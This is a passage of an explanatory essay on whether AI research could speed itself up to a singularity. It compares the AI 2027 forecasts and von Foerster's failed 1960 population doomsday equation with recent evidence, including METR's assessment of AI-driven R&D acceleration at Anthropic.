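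To choose that number, Lifland estimated how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, before checking what his estimates would imply. He got 93 per cent from comparing jumps at the scale of hours with jumps at the scale of weeks, and 70 per cent from comparing weeks with years. The table above puts infinity just over a year away at 70 per cent and about four years away at 92 per cent. He settled on 92 partly because 70 fitted the past badly.

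Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, ran the new model with steady doubling and his other numbers unchanged. This delayed full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. The date therefore depends about as much on whether the recent pace continues as on whether the doubling time shrinks.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said he had set the original 90 per cent crudely, because it seemed roughly reasonable. He now gives about a 90 per cent probability to some form of acceleration, with a wide range for its strength. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and have the curve reach infinity in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland said such forecasts cannot currently avoid this problem.

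Longer measurements would help, but they may not be available. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027 because long tasks cost so much to build and time. He feared that nobody could then tell whether horizons were heading to infinity or growing steadily. By the time of the AXRP interview, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure current systems.

### What the infinite value means

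Some growth laws, like the tangent curve, reach infinity at a finite point. A law that gives an infinite number of computers at a finite date stops applying before then, because it leaves out whatever slows the growth. One contributor to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning that nothing works perfectly and that power and equipment fail.

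Subtracting x³/1000 from the right side of dx/dt = x² adds such a term. At first it makes almost no difference, and x reaches 100 at t = 0.995 instead of t = 0.990. But the subtracted term grows faster than x², and x levels off at 1,000. Someone who had tracked x only up to 100 would have seen growth that looked almost exactly as if it would reach infinity at t = 1.

Some resistive terms only delay the singularity, however. Subtracting x/2 instead moves it from t = 1 to about t = 1.39, because the drive outgrows the resistance. To rule out a singularity, a critic has to name a resistance that grows faster than the drive. A useful forecast also has to specify the level at which the resistance overtakes the drive, since x could level off at 1,000 or at a trillion.

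The forecasters at the AI Futures Project don't use the infinite value either. In their original model, they followed the curve only until the superhuman coder arrived, then switched to another method. In their later model, AI ability eventually levels off at the limits of intelligence.

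## A singularity forecast whose date has passed

In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) of the University of Illinois calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day.

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. They forecast infinite growth at a finite date, though their forecast has nothing to do with thinking machines. Their equation gives a number for every year, so people could check the forecast before 2026.

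### One player against nature

The paper defines productivity as births minus deaths per individual per year. If productivity is constant, the population grows exponentially. Usually productivity falls as the population grows, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. The population then levels off along an S-curve, as fruit flies do in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes.

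Von Foerster and his students argued that people might be an exception because they communicate. In game-theory terms, animals that cannot communicate play against one another, and what one wins another mostly loses, but people can form coalitions. In the extreme case, all of humanity acts as a single player whose only opponent is nature, and each extra person makes the coalition more versatile. They cited the growth of cities and of mass communication as evidence that people were moving in this direction.

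On this view, productivity rises with the number of people, N. The authors wrote it as a₀ · N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants that the data must supply. Total growth is productivity times the number of people, so

dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k)

The exponent is above 1 for any positive k, which is enough for N to become infinite at a finite date. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the date of the infinity. The authors called that date "doomsday".

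### Twenty-four estimates and a birthday

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, out of reference works such as the *Encyclopedia Americana*. They discarded figures that seemed merely to repeat one another. Then they chose the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible:

- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years
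- K = 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

Because k is so close to 1, the exponent in the growth law is about 2.01, so growth was roughly proportional to the square of the population. This is the law dx/dt = x² from the previous section. The equation typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent, a small error for two thousand years of data. Fowler (1983) also reported in *Binary Population Growth Processes* that growth proportional to the square of the population fitted the estimates.

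The authors playfully ran their equation backwards, which put the first human being, a population of one, about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. In the same spirit, they claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The exact day was another joke. The fitted value of 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains this in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) and adds that the science doesn't support a particular day. The margin of 5.5 years either way covers about 4,000 days and runs into 2032, so a stubborn defender could say that the forecast hasn't failed yet.

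### The equation and the actual population

The table gives the equation's value at the start of each year, in billions of people. Most of the actual figures come from Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021). The 2000 figure is a straight-line interpolation, and the 2025 figure comes from United Nations data in HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

| Year | Equation | Actual | Error of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
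| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12% too low |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 13% too high |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 66% too high |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | Nearly 12 times the actual figure |

Even allowing for the stated margin, the equation predicts too many people. If doomsday comes in 2032, the latest date within the margin, and each of the other constants takes the value in its range that gives the fewest people, the equation still gives about 22 billion people for 2025.

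However, the equation beat most demographers' projections throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and the population began to fall behind it only around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science*, James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). The table supports Umpleby's title, since the world had 5.0 billion people in 1987 and the equation gave 4.7 billion.

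But the total population was a slow indicator of whether growth was following the equation. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1 per cent a year, faster than the 1.7 per cent the equation required. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7 per cent when the equation required 2.2, and between 1987 and 2011 by 1.4 per cent when the equation required 3.9. Cohen, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s. The equation required the rate to keep rising as the population grew, but within a few years of the paper's publication it was falling. The population had been so far above the equation's figure that it did not drop below it until about 1993.

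The equation's good record after 1960 is weaker evidence than it seems, because its predictions were too low for three decades, briefly right as the predicted and actual curves crossed, and too high ever since. Anyone who tested the mechanism instead of the total could have found the problem much earlier.

### Where the feedback broke

Von Foerster's forecast depended on each increase in population raising the growth rate itself. Several of the 2026 reports, including UA.News, say incorrectly that he assumed exponential growth, which would never have given him a date.

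The growth rate had risen mainly because fewer people were dying. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that more children survived because of medicine, hygiene and better food production, and that people did not simply decide to have more babies. Falling deaths can speed up growth only until deaths reach zero. In 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. At that birth rate, the population would have grown by only 3.5 per cent a year even if nobody had died. The growth rate required by the equation passed that level in the late 1990s and reached 53 per cent a year by the start of 2025.

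Birth rates fell, and the global rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Families had fewer children as more of them survived, and Origo names contraception and the move to cities as further causes. Von Foerster and his students had cited cities as a sign of the cooperation they expected to speed up population growth. Cohen told Newsweek that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

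The feedback had two links. More people produced more technology, and more technology allowed more people to live. The second link broke, but nothing in the population record shows that the first one did, and technology kept improving after 1960.

The same break may explain what happened to the world economy. Over most of history the time it took for world output to double kept getting shorter, much as the hyperbolic law requires, and around 1960 it stopped getting shorter. For thousands of years people had turned extra output into extra people, some of whom made discoveries that raised output again. Once families became smaller, extra output went into higher incomes and more machines instead, and a tractor can't invent anything. On this account falling birth rates cancelled an economic singularity along with the demographic one. (It could come back if AI systems took the place of the missing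 researchers.)

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on rough data. Until a few centuries ago nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so estimates of early world output are largely population estimates converted into another unit. It is therefore unsurprising that the two curves have a similar shape, and they shouldn't count as independent confirmations of the feedback.

### Did anyone mean it?

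*Science* printed letters that called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors' replies defended the mathematics and the conclusions. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern used von Foerster's archive and found that von Foerster wrote these replies alone, although they carried all three names. When the editors sent him one letter before publication, he took it for criticism and wrote a withering rebuttal. He learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his answer.

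Other readers took the equation at face value. It appeared in textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason farmers needed pesticides. In 1971 it came up in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court.

As the date approached, Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast in *Science* in 2026, in *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Luis Rocha (2026), who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall does justice to the paper's new method, early successes and eventual failure, but overlooks that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. By his account, von Foerster wanted to show that it is hopeless to extrapolate a fixed model of a system that can regulate itself, and that people should limit population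 growth before the planet did.

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a real danger. MacEachern, who notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, doesn't think von Foerster and his coauthors believed in the date either, though he finds nothing in the archive that settles what they intended.

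If Rocha is right, von Foerster was not mistaken about 2026, but the equation was still wrong, and the people who cited it in committee rooms and textbooks were relying on the equation, not on his private opinion of it. Rocha's larger claim, that the paper was really about the failure of extrapolation, is harder to accept as a reading of the text. The paper does say that people could take control of their numbers, but it also states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and expresses "considerable confidence" that food technology will keep up for at least three more generations. One can assume those sentences were not meant seriously, but then hardly anything in the paper could count against Rocha's reading.

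*Science* also found errors in several of the calculations, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Weltuntergang am 13. November?*. One error, which doesn't affect the date, is the paper's statement that the population doubles in 0.445 of the time left until doomsday. Its own formula and constants give 0.503.

### Later fits, later dates

Other researchers have since fitted similar curves and found other dates. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, 2001) puts the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic output. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020) fits a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Its median date for infinite output is 2047.

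The data don't determine such dates very well. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes how Johansen and Sornette tried three singularity years on population data up to 2000. The fits gave a k of 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. A later date can be offset by a steeper curve. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* reports a reasonably good fit with doomsday around 2100 and a k of 1.17. The real uncertainty was therefore much larger than the 5.5-year margin, which assumes that a curve of this form is correct and will stay correct.

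Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, plots one divided by the population, which makes the date easier to read. If population follows the hyperbolic law with k = 1, this value falls in a straight line and reaches zero on doomsday. The data from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000 the points bend away from it.

Yakovenko rounds off the corner where the line would hit zero, using a formula that physicists use for similar cases. The population then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite, and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. But the fall comes from the symmetry of the formula he chose, and data from before the peak can't confirm it. Sergei Kapitza had earlier rounded off the same law in another way, and in his model the population levels off without falling. The United Nations expects the population to grow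 until 2084, when it will peak at 10.3 billion. Its estimate for 2026, about 8.3 billion, is already slightly above Yakovenko's maximum, although he fitted World Bank figures, which are a little lower.

Yakovenko's most damaging result for the 1960 paper is that hyperbolic growth at the pace that points to 2030 began only around 1700, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Growth before then followed a much slower curve. If it had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today, and the curve would reach infinity in the year 3130. Von Foerster and his students said that Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, would have missed 2026 by 110 years if she had made the forecast. With Yakovenko's curve for the years up to 1700, she would have missed it by eleven centuries.

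### "If it grows as it has grown"

The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional. Population will approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". It has not grown that way, so a defender can reply that the claim was never refuted. In April 1962 the same authors added to the debate with *'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for what follows from a set of assumptions, and "forecast" for what they expect to happen.

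If "grows as it has grown" means "follows this equation", the reply is correct. The claim is then arithmetic, and no fall in the birth rate could make it false. It is also useless as a warning, because it leaves open whether the population is likely to follow the equation.

The paper claims that the equation describes two thousand years of growth, but Yakovenko's refit contradicts this. If growth before 1700 points to 3130 and growth after 1700 points to 2030, then "as it has grown" doesn't determine a single date, even for somebody who accepts the condition. The paper also argues that the pattern should last because people who communicate raise one another's productivity. After the 1960s, however, productivity fell even though communication and cities kept growing.

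A better defence is that the forecast may have helped prevent the outcome it predicted. The authors wrote that the population needed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", which in 1960 meant roughly halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to just over two children. MacEachern points out that the world has since done roughly what they recommended. If people had fewer children because of such warnings, the forecast's failure is little evidence that the equation was wrong.

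Some governments tried to limit births. But a couple who stopped at two children because both were likely to survive, or because they lived in a small city flat, were not responding to the size of the world's population. To the extent that birth rates fell for reasons like these, nobody had to operate a control mechanism, and the growth law was wrong because it did not account for people having fewer children as they become healthier and more urban.

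The paper could have made its condition testable by stating in advance what would count as failure. Its equation requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so the paper could have said that the date would no longer hold if population growth stayed below that rate for ten years. That had happened by the late 1980s, almost forty years before the forecast date.

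## Whether AI research speeds itself up enough

A growth law with an exponent above 1 reaches infinity at a finite date, but someone still has to show that AI research follows such a law. World population seemed to follow one for centuries, then stopped doing so. In AI research, better systems increase the amount of research done, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if the extra research outweighs the added difficulty.

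### Returns to research

Suppose a company has AI do all of its research. It measures the efficiency of its algorithms by how little computing power they need to train a system of a given ability. Each time efficiency doubles, the AI does twice as much research in a month. The first doubling takes twelve months.

If an AI first doubles its research speed in twelve months, and each later doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second doubling takes nine months, because the AI does 1.5 times the work at twice the speed. The third takes under seven months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months, the third 27 and the fourth more than 40. In both cases, AI builds its own successors and ideas get harder to find. The dividing line between speeding up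 and slowing down is when each doubling requires exactly twice as much research as the last, so that every doubling takes twelve months.

The *return to research* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, when progress runs at a steady pace. If effort must grow by half for each doubling of efficiency to arrive on schedule, the return is about 1.7. If effort must triple, the return is 0.63. If AI does all the research and its output keeps up with its efficiency, any return above 1 gives runaway growth.

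Sceptics often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. Each doubling of effort therefore returned about 5 doublings of density. This didn't lead to runaway growth because people did most of the research, and denser chips don't produce more people. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown several times as fast as productivity, which puts the return well below 1. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so that finding alone doesn't show which of them AI research resembles.

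### Automation, bottlenecks and demand

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines when automation could make an economy grow explosively. If machines take over the production of goods while people continue to do research, growth rates can rise forever, but output stays finite at every date. If machines also take over research, output can become infinite at a finite date, unless ideas get harder to find too quickly. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the outcome depends on whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns. The article also covers growth in computing power, which the 2017 paper's single equation left out, and reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

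The three economists also explained why nearly complete automation may achieve much less than complete automation. If a tenth of research time goes into a task that no machine can speed up, infinitely fast machines for everything else would make research only ten times as fast. The slow task takes up a growing share of the time and money until it limits the speed of research as a whole.

Running experiments may be the slow task in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. They might need fewer experiments if they chose them better, but nobody knows how many fewer. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the paper, had tried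 to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. He reasoned that if computers and software can easily replace other inputs, firms should buy more of them as they get cheaper. Computers should then make up a growing share of all capital, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, and productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. Most of his tests did not show a singularity approaching. Both shares had been rising, but too slowly to bring a singularity for many decades, and productivity growth was not accelerating.

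His data come from before the current AI systems, but newer figures for the whole economy look similar. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Such tests can refute the claim that an economic singularity is already under way, but they are poor at detecting a feedback loop inside a few AI companies, because its effects would have to spread through the rest of the economy before they affected national statistics.

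In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), the Australian economist John Quiggin asks how total spending on computation changes as its price falls. The answer depends on the *elasticity of demand*, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one per cent. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same. At 1.5, they buy about 2.8 times as much and spend 41 per cent more, and at 0.5 they spend 29 per cent less. Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant.

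He thinks that if AI agents became superintelligent, AI would grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform coding and mathematics but leave many other fields largely unchanged, and investors may lose most of what they have put into data centres. In late November 2026 he found the second outcome "a bit more plausible". He published these views as the introduction to his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book.

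Demand for AI matters to the feedback because revenue pays for chips, and chips make better AI. This loop is slower than the one inside a laboratory, where AI improves its own algorithms. Investors currently supply most of what AI companies spend, and a company with self-improving algorithms could keep going for a while on the chips it already had.

### Thorstad's objections and the software-only reply

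In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average human. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, that its defenders haven't provided it, and that the growth assumptions behind it are implausible. His general reasons are that ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the rest, and physical resources run out. He also points to fields such as computer chess, where exponential growth in computing power produced only roughly linear improvement in performance.

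Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, which Good never met. His observations about diminishing returns are weaker, because the chip industry's return to research was about 5 despite steeply diminishing returns.

In the chess example, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Each fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Neither scale measures how much more research a better machine can do, and the feedback depends on that. A modest gain in reliability could let a system finish experiments it used to abandon, or it could make no difference to research.

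Forethought, a non-profit research group, has tried to estimate how much AI progress would speed up if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed, so that only software could improve. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) considers returns to research from 0.4 to 3.6. It estimates about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Davidson has also raised the possibility of a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year.

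These are informed guesses, and the range for the return extends well to either side of 1. They also assume that AI research no longer involves people at all, which no company has achieved. But they answer Thorstad's charge that nobody had defended the growth assumptions, and they clarify which number is in dispute.

### A first calculation of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback into three parts and multiply them:

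return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

Each part is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one per cent change in another. If their product is above 1, AI progress accelerates even with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. The paper calls this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. It is the same condition as an exponent above 1 in Moravec's laws, but split into parts that people might measure.

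The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research effort is about 1. Epoch's data imply that the effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5 in the paper's units. The product therefore reaches 1 if each additional point on the index raises research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

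The paper then estimates the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which gives the feedback a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs. The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also argues that the effect of each point is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

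The conclusion is sensitive to the estimated return to research. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else raises the return to about 2.1 and lowers the break-even point to about 7 per cent, so the estimated 9 per cent is enough. But the original estimate of the return could just as easily be too high. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than the paper assumes, the same progress implies a lower return.

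Two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" in a 2026 note for METR, where both work. After going through the likely bottlenecks, they said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In the same month as the paper, the technologist Ramez Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the paper's figures imply that a bit less than twice as strong would be enough. Both put the loop below the threshold, but they disagree by a factor of three or more about how far below.

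### Time horizons and the capability index

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the systems it produces should be improving faster. METR's time horizon seems to show this. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. That is much faster, but a horizon that doubles every 89 days is still growing exponentially. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the doubling time would keep shrinking.

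The longest tasks matter most for detecting such a speedup, but they are the least well measured. METR increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

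Epoch AI's index has been steadier. Its scale is closer to logarithmic, so a constant gain in points per year means exponential growth in the computing power that would be needed to reach the same ability. The best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, faster than before, with no clear change in pace since then. Epoch tests such trends by preparing the data in four ways. One fills in the days between record-setting models, so that a company doesn't seem to be making faster progress merely because it releases models more often.

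Both measures also include the effect of ever larger computers, and a company can speed up progress for a time by buying more computing power. To separate that effect from the effect of AI research speeding itself up, researchers need to know what is happening inside the companies.

### Evidence from inside the companies

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and a typical employee in a survey of 130 estimated a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic said these figures probably overstate the true gain.

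In September it published a more direct measure. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. To "lead" meant doing the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A quarter of the work is a lot, but it needn't mean much for the overall pace. If Claude did that quarter instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. (AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger.)

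In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Markus Brinsa, who runs an advisory firm, writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) that the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

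OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to step in. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI's announcement in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from about $150 a day in June to about $600 in late August. The increase is evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but spending is an input to research. If progress didn't speed up in proportion, the increase would be a sign of falling returns.

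### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing and surveys. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

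The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. He points out that public models alone could still show one jump and an otherwise unchanged trend. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so Epoch's steadier trend and METR's steeper one could both be accurate.

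The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start it but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more information.

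Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. The finding is therefore an expert judgement from people with unusual access, which is much stronger evidence than a company's press release but weaker than a result that others can reproduce.

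Anthropic has a policy threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), it requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in early November that it "may imminently" reach this point. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

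Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour about tenfold to double the pace of AI progress. AI capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments count equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate further.

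This is close to what the staff say. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The match is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because Cotra's multiplier rests on an assumed formula and the staff were polled informally.

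At Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 per cent a point, research effort should double over about four and a half points of the index. If the internal model scores less than that above Mythos 5, and if the polls reporting doubled productivity are accurate, the feedback has become strong enough to sustain itself. The second condition is doubtful, because research effort also includes chips, so it does not double just because people say they are twice as productive.

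### A faster pace or an ever faster one

Even if METR is right that AI has doubled the pace, the feedback could be too weak for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Suppose each unit of progress due to people and additional chips produces, through better AI, another half a unit. That half produces a quarter, the quarter an eighth, and the total approaches two units. AI then doubles the rate of progress, and the rate stays doubled as long as people and chips keep increasing as before. If companies stopped adding either, progress would gradually slow. With a feedback strength of 0.56 instead of 0.5, as in the September calculation, the total is about 2.3 units, close to what METR found. The match may be a coincidence, since the index also depends on training compute.

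At a strength of 0.9, the same sum gives ten units, and at 1 it has no limit. Feedback below the threshold can therefore still produce a very large acceleration. Cotra warns in her subtitle that a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year" if the acceleration compounds. But she estimates that doubling the pace took about ten times the labour. Doubling it again would take about another tenfold increase, and perhaps a larger one, because the easy ideas would be gone. AI may well provide that increase, but the first doubling doesn't guarantee that it will.

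Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which the feedback exceeds the threshold for a while and then falls below it. One cause is a ceiling on efficiency. If software uses half of a chip's capacity, no amount of research can make it more than twice as efficient. Another cause is that AI may improve the parts of model training where it can test a change quickly, but not the design decisions that take months to judge. Eventually the parts it doesn't improve account for nearly all of the resources that training uses.

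A third comes from scale. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a big improvement in algorithms may be of little use until the company has built enough computers for those runs.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. A public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time provides some evidence for this. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, and that each one per cent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. When METR set six AI models to work on an already highly tuned version, they made only small contributions. Those models were released before the ones behind Anthropic's recent figures, so the result may not hold for long.

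The acceleration could also be real but limited to well-specified tasks. METR measured tasks of this kind, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports its caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Improving an algorithm is a well-specified task with a score, so AI could keep getting better at it, and the feedback could sustain itself, while progress in less measurable work stayed at its old pace. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that surpass people in every intellectual activity, so runaway improvement in coding and optimisation alone would not be enough.

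To tell a temporary acceleration from a self-sustaining one, researchers would need to track the strength of the feedback over time as well as the speed of progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A company could also randomly assign research teams a newer or an older model and compare what they achieve. A simpler substitute would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If their answers showed that extra researchers were nearly useless without extra chips, runaway progress from software alone would be unlikely.

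Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated or how much of their improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

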